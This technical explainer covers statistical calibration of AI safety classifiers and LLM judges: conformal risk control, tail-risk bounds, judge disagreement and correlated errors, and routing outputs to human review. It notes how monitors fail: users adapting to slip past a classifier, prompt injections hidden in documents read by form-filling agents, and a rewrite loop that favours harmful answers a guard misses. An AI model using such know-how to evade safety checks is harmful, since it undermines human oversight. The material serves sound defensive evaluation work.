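Label sets treat every error in a class as equally bad. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any average loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The loss could be 1 for dangerous instructions that reach the user, 0.1 for a rude remark and 0 for anything blocked. If B is the largest possible loss, the operator chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies:

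(sum of losses on the n examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B amounts to assuming that the next output has the worst possible loss. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on that output is at most α. Under some further conditions it is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so the method is not much stricter than it needs to be. In a test on medical images, the researchers limited the average share of tumour pixels missed to 10%, using 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%.

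Suppose the operator in the running example wants at most 0.2% of all outputs to be harmful and reach the user. If k is the number of harmful outputs that would pass in a random sample of 10,000 labelled outputs, then (k + 1)/10,001 must be at most 0.002, so k can be at most 19. A typical sample has 18 harmful outputs that score below 0.5, so the threshold can be slightly above 0.5.

The method requires that more caution never increase the loss, which rules out some natural targets. The total number of errors, for example, can rise or fall as the operator lowers the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when this requirement isn't met, the expected loss can exceed α and come arbitrarily close to the maximum loss.

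The choice of denominator also matters. In the example, a limit of 2% would let the operator pass everything, since only 1% of outputs are harmful. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each proposed tap or typed text, and the agent carries out only those that score below the threshold. The paper describes α = 0.01 as keeping harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out by itself, but its formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent doesn't carry out. If the agent carries out only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

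### ConformalGuard

*ConformalGuard* (October 2026) tests the benign half of the method on a collection of 39,935 public emails. It uses 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and 7,991 others for testing, about half of them unwanted. Of the unwanted emails in the whole collection, 29% were phishing and 71% spam. Three models scored the emails. BERT, a small language model, was trained for the task, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o received only a prompt asking for a probability of phishing.

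The target was a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. In the table, "ordinary" means a threshold chosen on a separate validation set, and recall is the share of unwanted emails caught.

| Model | Distinct scores | Recall, ordinary | False alarms, ordinary | Recall, conformal | False alarms, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
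| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three models, but it greatly reduced GPT-4o's recall. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed nothing for the two prompted models, because neither can separate emails with the same score. Claude produced so few distinct scores that raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% changed neither its recall nor its false alarms.

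The comparison probably exaggerates the contribution of the conformal formula. With 2,000 legitimate emails and α = 0.01, the formula lets the software flag 19 of them, while a plain count would allow 20. That difference is too small to explain the fall in the false alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%. Chance is also unlikely to explain why a threshold meant to keep false alarms at 1% on 1,705 legitimate validation emails gave 4.0% on the test set. The ordinary procedure may have put a whole block of tied scores on the wrong side of the threshold, or the validation emails may have differed from the others. An operator who counts false alarms on a large benign sample and handles ties strictly should get almost the same result without the formula.

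Finer scores helped more. The researchers had GPT-4o score every email again with some randomness in its answers. Averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms at about 0.5% in both cases. However, the original, non-random scores are a fairer baseline, with 56.4% recall, and three runs cost three times as much as one. Breaking ties at random gave 80.0% recall with 1.1% false alarms, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number. Two identical emails could be treated differently, which would be hard to explain to a user.

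The paper also estimates the effect on an inbox where 2% of emails are unwanted. With BERT's scores, the conformal threshold lowered false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a reduction of 25 (95% interval 10 to 43).

Its proposed system uses three p-value thresholds. An email above 0.10 passes, one between 0.01 and 0.10 goes to an analyst, one between 0.005 and 0.01 goes to a specialist, and the software blocks the rest. At most 10% of legitimate emails should then be reviewed or blocked, and at most 0.5% should be blocked.

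The guarantee and the problem with ties also apply to the outputs of language models, since both depend only on ranks. Judges that state their confidence in words have similarly coarse scores, while guard models with readable token probabilities are more like BERT. The recall figures do not apply to language models, because the models tested may have recognised the collection an email came from as much as the phishing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could identify the collection 97.7% of the time. The paper also gives no guarantee about misses, which are usually the greater concern for a safety classifier.

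### Tail risk control for toxicity

The average loss can be low even when a few outputs are very bad. If 90 outputs have a toxicity of 0.01 and ten have a toxicity of 0.6, the average is about 0.07, but the average of the worst 10% is 0.6. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) set a limit on the average over the worst outputs, which is known as conditional value at risk.

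Their method samples responses until one has a machine toxicity score below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, people rate several responses to each of many prompts. For each possible cut-off, the researchers find the worst human rating for each prompt among the responses that would pass. They average only the highest of these ratings across prompts and add a margin for chance. They choose the loosest cut-off for which this figure, and the figure for every stricter cut-off, stays within the limit. The guarantee holds even if the machine scores differ from the human ratings, but more responses then fail and the method has to sample more. If a quarter of the responses to a prompt score below the cut-off, finding one takes four attempts on average.

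The experiment used 10,000 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text and up to 32 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. The "human" ratings came from Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier, rather than from people. The "machine" scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest for testing. Risk stayed at or below the limit, up to sampling error, and sampling took less computation as the correlation rose.

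This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. It is weaker evidence about real raters, who differ from a classifier in ways that a second version of it may not. Using synthetic ratings also avoided the expense of human rating, which could take up to 192,000 judgements to cover every response to 6,000 prompts. The guarantee for the paper's main method becomes exact only as the sample size approaches infinity. Two alternatives have guarantees at any sample size, but in the experiment they were more cautious and needed more attempts per response.

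### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies a similar bound to a system that corrects text as the model writes it. At the end of each claim, usually a sentence, a guard model checks the text so far. If the score for "safe" does not exceed the score for every category of harm by a set margin, the system deletes the claim and has the model write another. If the system gets stuck, it perturbs the model's internal state to produce more varied text.

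To certify a version of the system, the researchers run it on calibration prompts, average the risk and calculate an upper limit that should hold with a chosen confidence. For example, if the average risk on 100 prompts were zero, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 3%.

The tests used two sizes of Llama 3.1 on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the model's safety training. C-SafeGen had the lowest risk of the six methods compared, and the upper limits on risk were close to the risk observed. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 with stored intermediate results. Writing ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

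The "risk" in all these results is one minus the guard's probability of "safe", and no person labelled the outputs. If the guard gives a harmful answer a risk of 0.01, that answer adds only 0.01 to the total. Hu found that ShieldGemma, one of the guards used in C-SafeGen, missed half of the harmful items in a benchmark. The system also keeps rewriting until the guard classifies the output as safe, which favours harmful answers that the guard misses. The certificate therefore limits only the risk as scored by the guard, which could be far below the real rate of harm. Calibrating with human labels would fix this without changing the formulas.

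### Averages, groups and single outputs

The basic conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With 99 benign examples and α = 0.01, the software flags whatever scores above the highest example. Any particular set of 99 has a 37% chance of giving a true false-alarm rate above 1% and a 14% chance of giving one above 2%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the operator would need 299 examples. Bates and colleagues provide a version of the guarantee that holds with this kind of confidence for every threshold at once. *ConformalGuard* found that false-alarm rates varied widely with 100 calibration emails and recommends at least 1,000.

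The guarantee also holds only on average across outputs. If medical answers make up 5% of benign traffic, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% could mean a rate of 20% on medical answers and none elsewhere. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found an extreme case in agents that fill in form fields, such as the recipient and text of an email. Attackers had hidden instructions in documents the agents read. The average share of fields that were both corrupted and allowed through was limited to 10%. The actual share was only 2.9%, but it included every attacked field specifying where a message or payment should go.

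Calibrating each group separately solves this if each group has enough examples. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of fields containing passwords and similar credentials, so they had to pool these with other high-risk fields. For a safety policy with ten equally common categories of harm, limiting misses to 1% in each category would require at least 99 harmful examples per category, or 990 in total. If 1% of outputs are harmful, finding that many would mean labelling about 99,000 random outputs.

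No method can extend the guarantee to each individual output without further assumptions. Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous data, such a method would have to assign every label to every output.

Contested content is also difficult because the guarantee concerns the "correct" label, and raters may not agree on one. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the stated coverage may then fail, and describes a remedy in which the same text is entered into the calibration set several times with different labels. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, train one model to predict both toxicity and how much raters will disagree. A comment goes to a moderator if conformal prediction rules out neither "toxic" nor "non-toxic", or if the range of predicted disagreement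 exceeds a limit the moderator sets. They used only comments with at least ten raters, which raised the share of toxic comments from 8% to 39%, so their calibration would not transfer directly to ordinary comments.

Conformal scores reflect some of the disagreement between human raters. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with human raters on four moderation datasets and found that the models' uncertainty rose as raters disagreed more. But when a model chose a label that no rater had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones, so some of the worst errors will fall outside the uncertain region.

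### When traffic changes

Both p-values remain valid if only the prevalence of harm changes, because each compares an output with a single class. This is an advantage over calibrated probabilities, which need a correction for prevalence. However, changes in the content of either class affect the guarantee.

The size of the loss depends on the total variation distance, which is the most that any event's probability differs between two distributions. *ConformalGuard* gives a simple version of the bound, in which the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, where ε is the distance between the old and new benign outputs. Suppose a new feature leads users to request horror stories, which then make up 3% of benign outputs, and the classifier flags all of them. With α = 0.01, the false-alarm rate rises to almost 4%, the maximum the bound allows.

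*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general bound that lets the operator give each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states it as follows:

probability that the set contains the correct label ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ)

Here w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new output, Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new output swapped, and d is the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds.

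*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends giving older examples less weight, and the bound shows why. Suppose 800 examples date from before an update to the generating model, with a distance of 0.05 each, and 200 date from after it, with a distance of zero. With equal weights, the guarantee weakens by up to 4.0 percentage points. Giving the old examples a weight of 0.1 reduces this to 1.4 points, but it also shrinks the effective sample, which raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.10% to 0.36%. In practice, nobody can measure these distances accurately for text, so the bound is better for comparing weights than for calculating an error rate.

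Weights can also correct for a known change in the mix of traffic. Feng and colleagues weight each calibration example by its app's share of current use divided by that app's share of the calibration data. If coding questions went from 20% to 40% of traffic, each coding example would get a weight of 2 and every other example 0.75. This method needs no new labels, but it assumes the outputs within each type of traffic have stayed the same.

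For larger changes, the operator has to recalibrate, because monitoring can show that traffic has changed but cannot restore the guarantee. *ConformalGuard* advises freezing the model and its prompt first, then scoring a fresh set of labelled examples and calculating new p-values.

A biased calibration set causes the same problem even if traffic doesn't change. Operators often know only about the harmful outputs that their classifier flagged. In the running example, there are 820 of these, all with scores of at least 0.5. A 10% limit based on them would put the cut-off at about 0.64, and outputs scoring below that would lose the label "harmful". This would remove the label from 26% of all harmful outputs instead of 10%, because the calibration set omits the 180 that the classifier never flagged.

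Users who adapt to the classifier repeat whatever gets through and abandon what fails, so new harmful outputs tend to score lower than the harmful examples used for calibration. The distance in the bound can then approach 1, which leaves no guarantee about misses. The limit on false alarms is safer because these users do not change what benign outputs look like, but it would also fail if someone tampered with the benign examples. Recalibrating on recent harmful outputs restores the limit on misses only until users adapt again.

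## Measuring disagreement between judges

When two judges give opposite verdicts on an output, one of them must be wrong, so an operator can find signs of error without labelling anything. This works even if the judges return only a one-word verdict. But comparing verdicts cannot reveal an error that every judge makes, and recent studies show that language models share many of their errors.

### What to compare

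| Verdicts compared | What changes | Likely causes of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, asked twice | Nothing | Randomness in the judge |
| One judge, reworded instructions | The wording | Sensitivity to the prompt |
| Different judges | The model | Different training, different readings of the policy |
| Human raters | The person | Mistakes, an unclear policy, different values |

Different judges can also disagree because of randomness or wording, so an operator should measure how often each judge disagrees with itself before comparing it with others.

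### Disagreement rate, kappa and vote entropy

The disagreement rate is the share of outputs that two judges label differently. Suppose a second judge labels the 100,000 outputs in the running example. It flags 1,700, the same number as the classifier, but both flag only 950 of the same outputs. Each flags 750 outputs that the other passes, so they disagree on 1,500 outputs, or 1.5%.

Agreement of 98.5% sounds excellent, but two judges that each flagged 1.7% of outputs at random would agree on 96.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

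κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement here is 0.017² + 0.983² = 0.967, which gives a kappa of 0.55. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for anything less. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of judges.

Kappa falls when one label becomes rare, even if the judges stay equally accurate. The table shows this for two judges that each miss 10% of harmful outputs and flag 10% of benign ones, with independent errors.

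| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

A kappa from a balanced benchmark is not comparable with one from real traffic. Kappa is more informative when reported with the disagreement rate and the share of outputs that each judge flags.

Vote entropy measures how evenly a panel splits on a single output. If a share p of the judges vote "harmful", then:

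H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With two labels, the entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. A panel of five can produce only 0, 0.72 (for a 4–1 vote) and 0.97 (for 3–2). Entropy then ranks outputs in the same order as the number of minority votes, so it adds little to a vote count. It is more useful with three or more labels.

### From disagreements to errors

With two labels, each disagreement means that exactly one judge is wrong. When the judges agree, both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, b is the share of outputs on which both are wrong and d is the disagreement rate, then:

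d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Since b cannot be negative, the two error rates add up to at least d, and at least one judge has an error rate of d/2 or more. In the running example, the classifier makes 1,060 errors and disagrees with the second judge on 1,500 outputs. The second judge must therefore make between 440 and 2,560 errors. If it also makes 1,060, both are wrong on the same 310 outputs. Reviewing every disagreement would then uncover the classifier's other 750 errors but miss these 310.

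With more than two labels, the two judges can give the same item different wrong labels. The sum of their error rates is still at least the disagreement rate, but the equation no longer holds.

The disagreement rate alone doesn't put an upper limit on judges' error rates. Two judges that are each wrong on 10% of outputs disagree on 18% of them if their errors are independent (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), and on none if they make exactly the same mistakes.

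| Correlation between errors | Disagreement rate | Both wrong | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Both judges have the same error rate in every row. So if disagreement falls after an operator replaces a judge, it may be only because the new judge is more like the others.

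### One judge, repeated and reworded

A judge's safety verdicts on a fixed text can be very stable. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a Claude Opus judge graded the same outputs five times and was unanimous on 98.67% of them. Results varied much more when the same models generated new outputs. One model's share of unsafe outputs was 3 points above the baseline's in one run and 5.5 points below it in another.

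Verdicts are less stable when the choice is close. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when a judge chose the better of two answers from models of similar quality, an identical rerun changed 21.2% of its outcomes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 repeats. Safety verdicts on borderline outputs may be similarly unstable, and high average agreement across mostly clear outputs would hide this.

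Rewording a judge's instructions can greatly change its verdicts. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. The versions that gave the lowest and highest shares must have disagreed on at least about 24% of these responses, so at least one of them was wrong on at least about 12%. Zhang had no human labels to show which one.

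Most of this sensitivity came from copyright requests. Across the six models, the wording changed the harmful share by 39.6 points for these requests but by at most 5.4 points for any other category. The shared definition may not have settled the hard question of whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had three annotators check that reworded policies kept their meaning. Four small judge models then used the policies to assess records of AI agents' actions. Equivalent rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, over and above the changes in identical reruns. For three of the four judges, the most disruptive edit was moving a policy's exceptions into a separate section at the front. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". By the paper's own figures,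 edits that changed the policy's meaning had a much larger effect than edits that kept it, although the paper describes the judges' reactions to the two as comparable in strength.

More worryingly, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts occurred in clear cases after the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. That share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because half of the sampled cases were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full dataset. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed no more verdicts after equivalent rewording than when rerun with the same wording.

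*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* also used three wordings of one judge, the small model Llama-3.1-8B. All three gave the same label to 75.1% of about 2.46 million outputs. On almost all of the remaining 24.9%, at least one wording led to a different label, and the researchers sent these outputs to a further panel of judges. When one wording differs from the other two, two of the three pairs disagree, so an average pair disagreed on between 17% and 25% of outputs.

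That quarter reflects one small model's sensitivity to wording, not the share of outputs that are unsafe or mislabelled. The model gave the same label under every wording for 80.2% of outputs with the final label "compliance", but for only 48.3% of those labelled as safe help. Some of the disagreement came from conflicting instructions. If a response refused and then gave the requested content anyway, one wording called for "compliance", while another ranked "refusal" above it.

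Even if the judges had all agreed, their labels could still have been wrong. One person labelled 105 responses and agreed with the final automated label on 72. The automated label matched on only five of the 27 responses that this person labelled as safe help. When the researchers reviewed the differences, they found mistakes in both the person's labels and the automated ones.

### Different judges

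*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compared six judge models. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance and 56 requests that involved violence, crime or similar harms. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained enough warnings. The judges also assessed ten paraphrases of each advice response and translations of every response into five languages.

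The table shows agreement between the six judges on the English responses. The percentages are raw agreement.

| Criterion | Advice, agreement | Advice, alpha | Violence and crime, agreement | Violence and crime, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

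The judges agreed on the safety of advice no more than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, as inappropriate for a language model to give, while the other judges labeled most of it safe. This disagreement is about policy, and a more precise policy might remove it. Agreement was better on violence and crime, perhaps partly because GPT-4o-mini refused most of those requests, which made its responses easier to judge.

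Individual judges were more consistent with themselves than with each other, although raw agreement overstates their consistency. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on advice matched across all six languages 100% of the time, but it gave every response the same verdict, so alpha was undefined. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched only 80% of the time, but it used both labels, so alpha could be calculated and was 0.58. Paraphrasing lowered alpha for most judges on most criteria, but some paraphrases made an endorsement stronger or weaker, which could justify a different verdict.

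Judges were also better at detecting what a response contained than what it lacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi version of one response unsafe because it had no warnings, but rated the English original safe. The study had no human labels, so it measured consistency and not accuracy.

Judges can also disagree because they measure different things. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, a framework for testing jailbreaks, and compared a simple text rule with three model judges. The rule counts an attack as a failure if the response begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as a success otherwise. The model judges rate each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. Kappa between the rule and the model judges ranged from 0.071 to 0.126, while the model judges agreed moderately with each other.

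Kappa can be this low even when the rule counts every response that a model judge counts as a successful attack. Suppose the rule counts 50% of responses as successful attacks, and the judge counts 5%, all of which the rule also counts. They agree on 55% of responses, but they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.10. The rule counts many more successful attacks than the model judges do because it includes confused, irrelevant and harmless answers. Its disagreements with them mostly show that the absence of a refusal is a poor sign of harm.

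### Errors that judges share

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, and this was more common among accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

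Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Kohli treated the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The correction for several outputs from one user also works for several judges with similar errors. It gives the panel 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes, so the panel is worth about two judges with independent errors. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

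The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items. They were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, so verdicts in this data were less reliable when the judges disagreed. Having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

Those tasks were not about safety, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset. Each judge had to identify which response in a pair was labeled as preferred.

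| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The judges from three different companies had the most similar errors, and their majority vote was less accurate than the judges were on average. The mixed panel did best, though with only 300 pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance. On a general benchmark, the mixed panel again had the most effective votes, but the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

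Wrong reference labels may explain part of the correlation between strong judges. If three accurate judges all contradict a wrong label, their agreement is counted as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation, but they report this for small open-weight judges. Those judges make many more errors than strong judges do, so wrong labels affect their correlation less.

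The evidence is mixed on whether judges from the same model family make more similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations within families on one dataset but not on another. Choosing judges from different families is therefore sensible but does not make their errors independent.

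Shared errors also affect comparisons between two systems. If ten judges vote on 100 outputs, treating their votes as 1,000 independent observations makes any difference between the systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference that was no longer significant when each pair of responses counted once.

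### Splits among human raters

Human raters disagree because someone made a mistake, the policy is unclear, or the raters have different values. Asking the same raters again some weeks later helps identify mistakes, since a careless vote is more likely to change than a considered one. Each rater's vote is therefore worth storing, not just the majority label.

A small group of raters can easily get the majority view wrong. If 60% of all potential raters would call an output harmful, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it benign 35% of the time. With five raters, this happens 32% of the time, and with 100, about 2% of the time.

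A majority label, even a correct one, doesn't show how many raters disagreed with it. If raters split 60–40 on an output, no verdict can match more than 60% of them, and two raters chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. A judge that agrees with the 40% makes a much less serious error than one that contradicts every rater, but scoring against the majority label counts each as one error.

The majority can also outvote the people best placed to recognise a harm. Suppose 100 people rate a joke about a group that 20 of them belong to. If 18 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80 call it harmful, the majority label is "benign" by 70 votes to 30. Whether that label is right depends on whether the policy is meant to protect the group or to reflect the average reader.

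An operator can instead collect labels under more than one standard. A dataset used by Weng and colleagues labels each case under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differ for about 10% of cases, and an operator can report a judge's results on these cases separately.

A panel of models is a poor substitute for human raters on contested content. In Kohli's data, the entropy of the models' votes had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the entropy of the human votes. Kohli also estimates that ten human labels provided four to six effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models did.

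### Choosing a panel

The operator should settle the policy text first and give every judge the same full version, including exceptions and examples. The instructions and model versions should then stay fixed, because a change to either can look like a change in the outputs. The operator should also record failed calls in their own category. The script in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* counted them as "safe", which can make a model look safer than it is.

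Candidate judges should come from different model families and, if possible, differ in size and training. Each needs the same rerun and rewording checks as a classifier. If a judge disagrees with itself almost as often as it disagrees with the others, its votes add mostly noise.

People then need to label a subset of the outputs, because consistent judges can still be inaccurate. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used small models to judge whether answers based on conflicting documents were dangerous. Kappa between these judges and human labels was only 0.12 to 0.38, and the judges overstated the rate of dangerous answers by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7.

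This subset must include outputs on which the judges agree, because any errors they all share are among those outputs. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 labelled examples to choose between voting rules, and Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after about 200. Errors were common on the tasks in both studies, so a safety classifier's traffic, where errors are rarer, requires more labels. Suppose three judges agree on 97,500 of the outputs in the running example. If people check 300 of these at random and find no errors, up to about 1% could still be wrong. That would be 975 errors, almost as many as the classifier's 1,060. Drawing separate samples from the outputs that all judges flag and those that all judges pass makes better use of the labels, because harmful outputs are so rare in the second group.

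The operator can use the labels to calculate each judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate, the correlations between the judges' errors, and the accuracy of the majority vote. Another judge is worth adding only if it makes the vote more accurate on labelled outputs that were not used to choose the panel. Large panels are rarely worth the cost, since Kohli found that five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as nine. If the best single judge is more accurate than the panel, the operator can use that judge's verdicts and keep one or two others to find outputs that need closer review.

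## Choosing which outputs a person should review

Most operators cannot afford to have people check every doubtful output, so they need to decide what review is for. It can find contested content, so that people make the value judgement instead of software, or it can prevent automatic decisions that are likely to be wrong and harmful. A signal that works for one aim can be useless for the other. For example, raters may split evenly on a mild joke about vicars, even though neither passing nor blocking it does much harm. Raters agree that programming advice about "killing" a child process is harmless, so blocking it is clearly a mistake.

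### Finding contested content

Yadav compared the two aims on the same 142,658 comments, using a cheap commercial model called "System One" in the study. About 25,000 of the comments were a random sample, and Yadav chose the rest to include more comments that split the raters. The first signal was how close the model's toxicity score was to 0.5. This signal had failed to find the comments that split the raters (an AUROC of 0.46).

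The second signal came from six narrower questions: whether the comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. Yadav put the probability from each answer into the formula for vote entropy and averaged the six results. Suppose a comment scores 0.96 for toxicity, 0.5 for both insult and identity attack, and 0.01 for the other four. Its toxicity score suggests little uncertainty, but its average entropy is 0.39, compared with 0.08 for a comment that scores 0.01 on all six.

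This spread over sub-questions reached an AUROC of 0.75. It needs no labels, and asking all the questions cost $0.000025 per comment. The improvement is smaller when compared with a simple word-based classifier trained on the same ratings, whose confidence reached an AUROC of 0.70.

The choice of questions matters. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, gave an AUROC of only 0.52. Every set of three from the original six did better. Yadav attributes this to the original six matching the kinds of toxicity the raters had in mind, which the other three do not.

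The signal also failed on a second dataset of 7,599 comments from a hate-speech collection. The spread over the same six questions again had an AUROC of 0.52, although the model still classified the comments well. On the smaller set of 435 comments, the spread helped two general-purpose models, but for the specialist toxicity systems it did worse than the ordinary score. An operator should therefore test such questions against human ratings made under its own policy before relying on them.

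Wawer and Chudziak had more success with 1,000 comments from the same hate-speech collection. They gave GPT-5.4-Nano five sets of instructions, which emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Under each set, the model decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. A second model measured how similar the five justifications for each comment were.

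| At least four of five agree | Justifications | Comments | Average disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Yes | similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| No | different | 635 | 0.73 |
| No | similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most when the five versions gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. Grouping comments by both reasons and verdicts identified the most disputed quarter with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the votes alone and 0.61 for one version's stated confidence. This advantage disappeared when all five versions had the same instructions.

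Human raters disagreed more on comments where the five versions agreed for similar reasons than on the ones where the versions agreed for different reasons, though there were only 41 of them. This contradicts the theory behind the method, which treats agreement for similar reasons as the safest case to automate. The method also cannot show why people disagree. In one example, a comment accused "these people" of destroying what "we" had built. The versions that emphasised harm and community norms removed it, while those that emphasised free expression and the law kept it. Knowing who "these people" were might have resolved the disagreement, even though it looks like a conflict of values.

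### The expected-cost rule

When the aim is to prevent costly errors, the operator should escalate an output if the automatic decision is expected to cost more than a review. Let q be the calibrated probability that the output is harmful, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and R the cost of a review. Passing the output has an expected cost of M × q, and flagging it has an expected cost of F × (1 − q). Software with a well-placed threshold takes the cheaper option, so the operator should escalate when:

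min(M × q, F × (1 − q)) > R

This is the same as requiring q to lie between R/M and 1 − R/F. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can leave inputs unclassified.

In the running example, suppose a miss has a loss of 5, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. Review is then worthwhile for outputs with a probability of harm between 10% and 50%. If each output's probability of harm equals the harm frequency in its row, only the 500 outputs scored 0.5–0.7 qualify. Each has a 24% probability of harm, so flagging one has an expected loss of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for reviewing it.

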